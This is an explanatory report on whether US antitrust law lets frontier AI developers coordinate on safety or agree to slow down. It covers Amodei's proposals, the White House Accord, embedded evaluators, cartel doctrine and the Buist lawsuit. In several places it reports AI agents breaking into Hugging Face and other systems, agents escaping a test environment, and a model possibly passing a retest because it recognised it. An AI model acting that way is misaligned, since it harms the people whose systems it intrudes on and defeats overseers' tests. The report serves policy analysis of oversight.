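OpenAI and Anthropic may not have disagreed about the law. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* notes that the talks Lehane described appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not a wider agreement to slow down. Companies can begin comparing safety methods without a waiver, but agreeing to limit progress is legally much riskier. Lehane's remark still hurt Amodei's case politically, because officials who wanted to refuse a waiver could now point out that Anthropic's main rival was managing without one.

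### Is the danger real?

Trump was the first official to respond. On Monday 14 September, he attacked the push for a slowdown on social media, in a rapid series of posts. He said AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". The press accounts quote no evidence for this claim.

The companies' best reply is that some of the harm had already happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and both companies confirmed it. Anthropic then published its own models' intrusions, although the disclosure was unflattering and the company was about to sell shares. These incidents do not show that AI could kill everyone, but the case for letting rivals discuss safety doesn't depend on extinction. The risk of a swarm of agents taking over the internet would be reason enough to allow it, if Amodei is even roughly right about that risk.

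None of the other officials defended the claim that the danger was a hoax. Ferguson, the FTC chair, said at Georgetown University on 15 September that the President would set the federal government's AI policy. In practice, this left the President, who had dismissed the danger the day before, to decide whether it was real.

At a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said he did not know whether the warnings of an existential threat were accurate, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He thought Congress could hold companies responsible for the damage their agents cause without first answering that question.

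### Are the companies sincere?

Ferguson objected to the combination of requests. When companies come to Washington for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption", he said, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought the rules would protect incumbents by creating barriers to entry, and that an exemption on top of them should make everyone suspicious.

The administration's position has become associated with the phrase "moat-digging". Mondaq reports that Ferguson told an audience in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq cites the Reuters report on his Georgetown appearance, but the version of that report in The Indian Express does not contain the phrase. Law360 used it in a headline on 7 October. Ferguson therefore probably said it in Washington, either at Georgetown on 15 September or at another event by early October. Law360's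 headline attributes the phrase to the Trump administration as a whole, although the Justice Department's answer was milder.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had made a similar complaint in a blog post on 13 September. He wrote that the rules for such an important technology could not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez, like Amodei, has an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make either of them wrong. Cohere competes with those companies and might have to pass tests they designed.

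Hawley accused executives of warning about the end of the world while avoiding responsibility for what their products do. He said "no, no, no" to the exemption, to letting the companies write their own regulations and to "them colluding any further". His alternative was a bill that would make developers liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. It would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

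The companies have a decent answer to Ferguson. OpenAI was not making both requests, since Lehane disclaimed the waiver on the same day that Ferguson spoke. A company that wants both may have an innocent reason, because a waiver could fill the gap until Congress acted. Claims Journal reported that any AI bill had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year. Anthropic had also agreed to let in evaluators before it received anything in return. The employees who signed the July letter were not the executives who would negotiate a cartel, though many of those employees presumably own shares.

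They could reply to Hawley that a waiver from competition law could let companies cooperate with their rivals while keeping each company liable for damage its own agents cause.

Gomez's objection is harder to answer. Even if Amodei is sincere, three large companies that set common checkpoints might choose ones that favor large companies. They could reduce the problem by admitting smaller developers and officials to the talks, but that would slow the talks and let more competitors learn one another's plans.

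### Does the law already allow what they need?

The Justice Department was considering cooperation between AI companies well before Amodei's essay. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, declined to comment on those talks. But he said his staff discussed information-sharing in AI "every single day", and that he was open to "creative solutions" if they protected competition, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

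By September, Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, was in charge of antitrust. At an event in New York on 17 September, he said that anyone from a frontier laboratory who wanted to discuss a concern "would get a meeting", but nobody had asked for one. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reports that the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks to deal with threats from AI.

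Two former enforcers also thought an exemption was unnecessary. Lina Khan posted on X on 14 September that existing law could deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products", and repeated her earlier point that AI is not exempt from the law. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said on The Verge's Decoder podcast that companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. He added that legitimate work on safety and security required no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

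This is the most serious objection to Amodei's request, because it would apply even if the danger were real and the companies entirely honest. Mondaq, which reports both former enforcers' remarks, also identifies the objection's weak point. The existing guidance, from 2014, covers technical information such as the signatures of known attacks and defences against them, but not companies' output or strategic plans. AI developers could plausibly use it as a model for sharing reports about rogue agents, but not for deciding together how fast to build the next model.

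Officials and companies were therefore partly discussing different things. Kanter and Woodward were right that rivals can work together on safety under existing law, as OpenAI was already doing. Amodei wanted something more, but his phrase "certain kinds of safety conversations" made his request sound like the work that was already allowed.

Kanter's other claim, that companies do not need to coordinate, depends less on the law than on whether a developer can slow down alone without falling too far behind in the race. Khan's point about defective products overlooks models that cause harm before they go on sale. Most of the agents in the July attack ran a model that OpenAI had never offered to customers, so rules that apply when a product goes on sale would have come too late.

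The companies have no good answer to Woodward's remark that nobody had requested a meeting. They had been discussing safety for weeks before he spoke. A company confident that its talks were innocent could have used the Justice Department's business review procedure, in which a company describes its plans and the department states how it would probably respond. In the companies' defense, Woodward spoke only five days after Amodei's essay, and Law360 reported that companies had approached regulators by early October.

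Some senators were more receptive. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported their attempt on 17 September. Claims Journal describes the proposal, by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, as a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. That description does not include agreements about pace either.

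### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with six AI companies about how to manage that danger (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In an executive order the same day, he told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law permits.

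Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models and ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

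There seems little reason to ask companies to monitor alignment and prevent unintended hacking if every danger is invented. The President may have meant only the more extreme predictions, or he may have wanted to calm the public without restricting the industry. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises his terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

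The Accord gave Amodei a version of his first step but not his second. None of the four layers limits how quickly capabilities may grow. The companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, so the administration was encouraging rivals to talk only two weeks after the FTC chair had called their request suspicious. Ferguson could say that the two positions are consistent, because common standards need not restrict output. But a voluntary accord does not change the Sherman Act, and companies that went beyond standards and discussed schedules in those meetings would have no more protection than before.

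No one can enforce the commitments either. The White House called them "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied at Hawley's hearing that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

### The November proposals

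Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. By then Anthropic was a public company, and he had shifted his attention from what developers might agree among themselves to what Congress should require of them. He proposed five principles for legislation:

| Principle | What it would mean |
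|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government can block training or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside frontier developers with access like that of employees |
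| Speed limits | Developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build the next one |
| Pacing | Capabilities grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up |

Hot Air, which is hostile to the plan, adds that the government would have to follow a defined administrative process before blocking a model. Even so, the power to block training would go well beyond anything in the EU's AI Act.

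The speed limit is modest compared with the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Four to six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to one year, and the delay would be shorter if developers used the waits to prepare the next training run. The proposal mainly ensures that people have time to examine what each generation of models can do before it starts improving the next.

The five principles do not include an antitrust waiver. In September, the second step was for companies to coordinate with one another. Amodei now describes that step as democratic governments and industry working together "to govern the pace of AI". That wording does not rule out a waiver, so he may not have given up on one, but he no longer puts it at the centre of his case.

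He would also need the waiver less if a statute required every frontier developer to wait 90 days, because each could comply without consulting its rivals, so their compliance would not be a conspiracy. In a September passage that The American Conservative quotes, Amodei had called regulation the most effective way to pace AI, because it also binds companies that would never cooperate voluntarily.

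This change answers half of Ferguson's objection, since a company that seeks only regulation is not asking for the combination that alarmed him. The other half remains, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Until Congress passes something like that plan, no law limits how fast developers can move, and they have no legally safe way to agree on a limit themselves.

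### What embedded evaluators can do so far

Amodei's first step has progressed furthest because a company can take it without anyone's permission. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

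OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI wrote that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Whether this gives the assessors enough independence depends on how OpenAI uses those rights. Redacting a customer's name is harmless, but a delay could keep a warning from the public until after a model's release.

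The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Accenture has a financial reason to avoid losing its contract with the company it inspects, so its reports will deserve more scepticism than METR's. Either evaluator would meet the Accord's terms, which specify no common auditor or testing method.

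The volume of material may limit the evaluators more than redactions do. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Hawley's subcommittee that agents work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Six people spending one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the July attack would need about 24 eight-hour days to review them. In practice, the evaluators will have to rely on AI for much of the reading, as METR did in August, with some errors.

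Evaluators can still do things that outsiders cannot, such as seeing a training run before its results become a product and asking engineers why they ignored an alert. In June, when OpenAI's staff decided that a suspicious test did not need to stop, an embedded evaluator might have objected, although the published arrangements do not give evaluators the power to stop a test.

Amodei also wanted evaluators to check whether rivals keep their promises to each other. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unusually well placed to tell each company whether the other is slowing down. But if it passed one company's training schedule to the other, the two would be sharing plans through an intermediary, which would raise much the same antitrust questions as a meeting between their chief executives.

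## Would an agreement to slow down be an illegal cartel?

If two AI developers stop training on the same day, whether they have broken American antitrust law depends mostly on what they said or agreed to beforehand. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, so the design of a pause matters as much as its purpose.

The most developed design is coordinated pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) sets out its steps. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and publishes no related research. The other developers are told of the failure and hold back their similar models too. They all resume only after the capability has been studied, precautions are in place and the models have been shown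 to meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described several ways to organise this, from public pressure to a legal requirement. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, worked out how American law would treat each of them. He returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too.

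### A company that slows alone

A company that stops work because of alarming results in its own tests has not made an agreement with anyone, so the per se rule cannot apply and the company needs no defence. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was a unilateral decision of this kind.

A company can still get into trouble for what it announces, because the FTC can pursue an invitation to collude under its own statute even if nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled such a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts for newspapers, whose chief executive had used a conference call with analysts to explain how a price war could end if the company's only rival cooperated. Anthropic's statement in June was also conditional on what its rivals did, but the comparison is loose because Anthropic was addressing governments as well as rivals and was not talking about prices.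 Even so, an offer to stop if rivals stop is safer to make to Congress than to a competitor.

A pause by only one developer achieves little. Anthropic wrote that it "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Felstead points to the 2023 letter that asked every developer to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

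### Companies that follow one another

Suppose Google stops training a model after a failed test and says so publicly. OpenAI reads the announcement, decides it can now wait, and stops too. Anthropic does the same. None of the companies has promised anything. Petrol stations on opposite corners behave this way when they match each other's prices, and courts do not treat such behaviour alone as an agreement.

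The leading case is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which telephone subscribers sued the big regional phone companies for staying out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the suit before trial because each company had its own reasons not to expand. Customers who sue must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel behaviour alone is not enough.

Courts usually look for additional evidence, such as meetings between the rivals or conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. People in the AI industry have argued for years that slowing down alone makes no sense, including in the employees' letter of July 2026. If four companies then slow down together, a plaintiff can cite that argument as evidence that none of them would have done so without some assurance from the rest.

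The companies' best answer is that their circumstances changed. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company has many reasons of its own to stop, including the risk that the victim will sue. And in the type of race that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, a company is better off pausing if it believes its rival will pause too. It can lawfully form that belief by reading the rival's press release, but press releases are unreliable because the rival may be exaggerating or may quietly start again. A pause that relies on announcements will therefore probably be short.

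### A shared auditor

Alaga and Schuett's auditor version is meant to provide the missing assurance without a contract between rivals. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, which tests every frontier model. If a model fails, its developer must stop certain work on it. The auditor also notifies the other developers, whose own contracts require them to stop certain work too.

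A company's promise to stop its own model if it fails is fairly safe legally, because the company restricts only itself. The difficulty comes from the cross-commitment, which requires a company to stop its model when a competitor's model fails. If Anthropic's model turned out to be able to break into banks, OpenAI would have to halt its own model even though that model had not failed. Felstead observes that one firm's failure would then suppress another firm's output, which may work just like a coordinated restriction.

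Developers could still be found to have an agreement with one another if each signed a separate contract. In 1934 the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight on every letter, and asked them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for an evening ticket. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct proof that the distributors had spoken to one another, because they knew he was inviting joint action and went along with it. Developers that signed with a common auditor would likewise know that the scheme depended on the others signing.

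Judges are now considering a modern version of this arrangement, in which rivals use the same pricing software. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived such claims, emphasizing allegations about nonpublic data and common price recommendations. An AI auditor would also hold rivals' private data and give them a common instruction, though about safety rather than price.

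Felstead thinks the developers could still plausibly ask to be judged under the rule of reason if the auditor is independent and its tests are objective and leave no room for discretion. They could lower their legal risk further by changing the cross-commitment so that one model's failure triggered immediate retesting of similar models instead of an automatic halt. Each developer would then stop only if its own model failed. But a model might behave well during the retest because it recognised the test.

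METR is the nearest thing to a common auditor today, but it has no power to stop Anthropic's or OpenAI's work.

### A signed pause

If the developers sign one contract committing all of them to testing, notification and pausing, they clearly have an agreement. Felstead thinks a court might condemn it per se as a "naked" output restriction, meaning one that is not part of a wider productive project.

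He relies on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which governs American college sport, had limited how many football games colleges could televise. The Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". It judged the NCAA's plan under the rule of reason instead, because rival teams must agree on the rules and the number of players before anyone can sell a football game. The Court still struck down the plan because it raised prices and gave viewers fewer games than they wanted.

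The exception doesn't fit AI well, because developers already sell models without agreeing on anything. They would have to argue that the market needs an agreement to continue. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has made a similar argument. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he wrote on LinkedIn that agreements preventing a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them.

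Under that doctrine, the rule of reason applies to a restriction that is a subordinate and reasonably necessary part of a legitimate joint project. For example, two surgeons who open a practice together may promise not to compete with it. A pause might qualify if it served a real programme of joint safety research and testing, but a bare promise to stop for six months would not, because it would not be part of any joint project.

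The companies' choice of words has not helped them. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the campaign group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that they had talked themselves into a dead end, when they could have emphasised common safety protocols and let delayed releases follow as a consequence. Holland & Knight likewise contrasts a pact to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is legally much better, but the race would continue if each company really set its own timetable.

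A safety pact could also turn into a more ordinary cartel. In Felstead's example, two developers fix prices by agreeing not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can pay for safety research. If one took business customers and the other took consumers to avoid duplicating work, they would be dividing the market. Courts condemn both practices per se. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former deputy head of the antitrust division, warned in Clubic that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could count as fixing quality, much as the German carmakers' pact did in Europe. Any common standard would therefore have to leave each company free to exceed it.

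### Why a pause that works resembles a cartel

Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and that each developer must be able to check that the others have stopped. Felstead replies that such features also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A company can make its promise more reliable only by handing a plaintiff better evidence:

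| Feature | What it does for the pause | What it does for a plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | Tells each developer what its rivals will do | Proves the agreement |
| Trigger and end date | Prevents arguments about when to stop and restart | Shows what customers lost, and for how long |
| Verification | Stops anyone from training in secret | Shows rivals monitoring one another's output |
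| Penalties | Make cheating unprofitable | Show that members expected one another to compete |

A fine for racing illustrates the problem best, because a well-run cartel also fines members for producing too much. In the earlier example of two companies in a prisoner's dilemma, where a catastrophe costs each of them 500, a company gains 15.6 by racing if its rival paces and 4.6 if its rival races. A fine of 16 would outweigh either gain, so both companies would pace. Each would then make an average profit of 39 instead of an average loss of 16, and the fine is small compared with that gain of 55.

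Competition law is meant to make cartels unstable. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels tend to fail when members can cheat in secret. Members also can't sue a cheater, because courts will not enforce an illegal contract. Developers that agreed to slow down because they feared a catastrophe would have the same difficulty holding one another to the agreement.

Even if a pause would eventually survive in court, a company's chief lawyer has to consider years of litigation, triple damages, follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials decide not to. Felstead thinks Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause under current law. He is much less worried about milder kinds of cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and he thinks projects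 like that would probably pass the rule of reason.

### Is extinction different from an unsafe building?

Even under the rule of reason, the companies would still have to persuade the court to count safety as a benefit, and *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes that harder. In that case, engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would endanger the public. The Supreme Court pointed out that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

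AI developers could point to real differences between a pause and the engineers' ban. The Court reasoned that a client who cared about quality could choose to pay more for it, but no customer can buy protection from somebody else's runaway AI system. Felstead notes that the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who take no part in any transaction. Courts can order an engineer to pay for a collapsed building, but they could offer no remedy after human extinction. The engineers' ban also covered every project, simple or complex, and had no end date, while a pause after a failed test would cover certain models until their developers had fixed the fault.

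The developers could also cite *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). Dentists had restricted one another's advertising, and a lower court had condemned the restrictions after a brief review. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a fuller review, partly because patients find it hard to judge dental work and misleading advertisements might distort competition. Buyers of AI probably find it even harder to judge what they are buying.

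Opponents would answer that the 1978 argument also involved harm to outsiders, since a falling bridge kills people who never hired the engineer. The dentists had limited what they said about their services, not how much dentistry they supplied. A good cause also does not easily persuade the Supreme Court. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), which Holland & Knight also discusses, lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court found the boycott illegal per se, even though better pay might well have improved representation.

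The more serious objection is that a judge would have to decide how likely the catastrophe is. The estimates built on Carlsmith's premises differ by a factor of more than 300, and a trial would not reveal which is closest. Even a tiny probability of everyone dying seems to justify a great deal, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If that were enough to excuse a cartel, any industry with a frightening enough story could form one, and companies would have a new reason to tell such stories.

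The differences between AI and engineering are good reasons to change the law, but weaker grounds for reading the existing law differently. In 1978 the Court left the choice between competition and safety to Congress. That choice still belongs to Congress when the danger is greater, and lower courts have to follow the precedent, so a defence based only on the risk of extinction would probably fail. Developers would do better to defend a short pause by pointing to a specific fault and showing that fixing it made the product better for customers.

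### A legal duty to pause

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute ordering every frontier developer to stop at a defined level of capability, because complying with a binding legal mandate "is plainly not a conspiracy among competitors". He also considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

If Congress mandated a slowdown, the features that count against a private agreement under antitrust law would be ordinary regulation. Congress would decide how much danger is acceptable and what would trigger the slowdown, officials would check compliance, and the government would collect the fines.

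Official encouragement is not enough to make an otherwise illegal agreement lawful. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and they claimed that federal officials had known about the purchases and approved them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that officials who "winked at" such a scheme could not make it lawful. The same would apply to meetings under the White House Accord.

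A statute would also protect companies only when they did what it required. If it required a wait of 60 days and the developers privately agreed on 120, it would not protect their agreement to wait the extra 60. But they can campaign for the statute together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law does not forbid joint lobbying, even by companies that hope to hurt their competitors. Amodei, Altman and Musk may therefore jointly ask Congress to slow them all down, but they are not allowed to agree to slow one another down while they wait for an answer.

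### Buist v. Anthropic

Four customers think the companies have already made such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent a nationwide class of other paying subscribers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

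The plaintiffs allege that competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have made them. They claim harm because slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They have asked for a jury trial, triple damages and an injunction, a court order that would forbid the conduct.

The plaintiffs built their complaint from press reports and executives' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It contains no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs allege that the companies' pact was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. For confirmation, they cite the remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, about the safety talks already under way.

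The plaintiffs also argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent. A court that accepted this argument would punish companies for raising a legal problem openly and give other companies good reason to keep quiet.

The case is unusual because the plaintiffs don't dismiss the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs accept that development needs to slow down, but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's accountability with collective restraint. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

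Conceding the danger is a coherent position for the plaintiffs, and it is also good tactics. The companies gain little by proving it, and the court can decide the whole case without deciding whether AI could cause human extinction. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is nearly the holding of *Professional Engineers*.

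#### Was there an agreement?

The weakest part of the complaint is its claim that an agreement existed. Amodei proposed that developers coordinate, and his rivals welcomed versions of the idea, but nobody named a date, a limit on computing power or a model to hold back. Amodei also wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, which suggests that they had not yet happened. Altman's post was about giving the public confidence in safety, and OpenAI can say that it was promising to bring in evaluators, which restricts nobody's output. Lehane's talks appear to have concerned safety cooperation too.

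The plaintiffs have more evidence than the subscribers in *Twombly*, who could show little beyond parallel behaviour. Here, one chief executive publicly invited the others to act together, and they publicly responded. *Interstate Circuit* also helps the plaintiffs, because the film distributors in that case never signed an agreement either. But those distributors imposed the restrictions the cinema manager wanted. The plaintiffs would need to point to something the AI companies did after 12 September that they would not have done otherwise.

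It will be hard to tell whether the companies slowed down by agreement or independently. OpenAI first paused training in August, before the essay. On 26 September, eight days after the lawsuit, Fortune reported a second pause after agents had again escaped from a test environment (*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Amodei disclosed Anthropic's training delay in November. A plaintiff could present these events as evidence of an agreement, but each company can point to its own security problems.

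If the judge finds the alleged agreement plausible, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. That evidence could matter more than the public statements. Messages between the companies about training schedules would make the plaintiffs' case much stronger, while notes about how to stop AI agents from stealing passwords would support the defence.

#### What have subscribers lost?

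The claim for damages looks premature, because subscribers had the same models at the same price on 18 September as on 11 September. To win damages, the plaintiffs must show an actual loss, and to measure it they must estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have become without the alleged pact.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a subscription costs $20 a month and that slower progress made it worth 5 percent less. Each customer would lose $1 a month, so ten million subscribers would lose $120 million over a year, which the court would triple to $360 million. This result depends on the 5 percent figure, which nobody has a good way of estimating. The companies would also argue that a model less likely to attack strangers or ignore its instructions is worth more to its users, so slower progress might not reduce the subscription's value at all, and might even raise it.

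The request for an injunction is stronger, because the plaintiffs need only show that a loss threatens them. An injunction would not force any company to speed up, and each could still delay a model for its own reasons. But it would block the second step of Amodei's plan, which anyone who believes the race argument would consider dangerous. The plaintiffs would answer that a law should address a dangerous race, and that their lawsuit leaves the companies free to ask for one.

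#### Where the case stands

SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case and go to arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a trial. On 27 October the subscribers urged the judge to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Arbitration clauses often require customers to bring their claims one at a time, and few people would do that to recover a few dollars.

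Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had denied SpaceXAI's bid to separate itself from the case. The class was still only proposed at that point, and the decision did not settle whether the four companies had agreed to slow down.

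## US guidance and legislation on safety cooperation

While *Buist* continues, developers have little guidance on how US officials would treat a safety agreement. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and do not appear to have replaced them. A bill in Congress would go much further than guidelines could, because it would protect some agreements to delay AI models as well as conversations about their dangers.

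### The missing guidelines

In the 2000 guidelines, the agencies explained how they analysed joint ventures, shared research and exchanges of information. They also described "safe harbours", meaning conduct they would not normally challenge. The main safe harbour covered companies that together held no more than 20 percent of the market, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*. It excluded agreements that are illegal per se, so it would have been little help to leading AI developers that simply agreed to slow down.

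The FTC voted 3 to 2 to withdraw the guidelines on collaboration among competitors a few weeks before President Biden left office, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). The FTC and DOJ said the guidelines relied on outdated policies and did not deal with technologies such as AI, and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. Bedoya (2024) argued in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* that the safe harbours had no basis in antitrust law and that businesses might mistakenly rely on them. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal and later, as FTC chair, said the majority had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment".

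The law firm Steptoe expected the withdrawal to make little practical difference, and the law itself did not change. But company lawyers who must approve a researcher's call to a competitor lost the document they would have cited.

On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into replacement guidelines. In its announcement, the Justice Department asked about joint licensing, algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labour, but did not mention AI safety. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement seems to have come out by early December. On 3 December the Justice Department announced AI guidance on a different subject, which STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes as advice to prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that build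 or use AI.

### What the submissions asked for

Several groups used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, wanted safe harbours for both AI security (protecting a system from attackers) and AI safety (making it behave as intended). The International Center for Law & Economics wanted the agencies to treat exchanges of technical threat information as lawful whatever the companies' market share. For joint research, it proposed a 25 percent limit on combined market share, borrowed from the EU. The leading AI developers would probably exceed that limit together.

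Neither proposal clearly covers a pause. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes a submission by Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, who would deny protection to "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation".

The best argument for a safe harbour is that legal uncertainty prevents useful cooperation. This loss is hard to see, but the clearest example is distillation, which Chinese developers use to copy American models. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Each American company sees only the accounts on its own service, so they would presumably catch more by sharing information. But Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum,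 testified that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it, "given existing antitrust concerns". Sharing a list of fraudulent accounts seems unlikely to raise the price of chatbot subscriptions.

One argument against a safe harbour is that industries have long used safety as cover for restricting competition. If officials announce in advance what they will not challenge, companies may describe all sorts of agreements as safety cooperation. Most of the evidence that antitrust law is blocking cooperation also comes from the companies and their allies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which argues for legislation, accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also hold cooperation back. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing safety without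 a safe harbour.

The argument for sharing technical information is still stronger than the argument against it, because officials can define the information narrowly and it reveals little about a company's commercial plans. The argument for agreements about when to release a model is much weaker, because customers lose real benefits while they wait.

### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

In April 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department issued a joint statement to companies that feared warning a competitor about hackers might break antitrust law. It said the law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The agencies drew on a letter from 2000, described by the law firm Hunton, in which the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to take action against the institute. Stanley Woodward alluded to the 2014 statement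 when he offered frontier laboratories a meeting in September.

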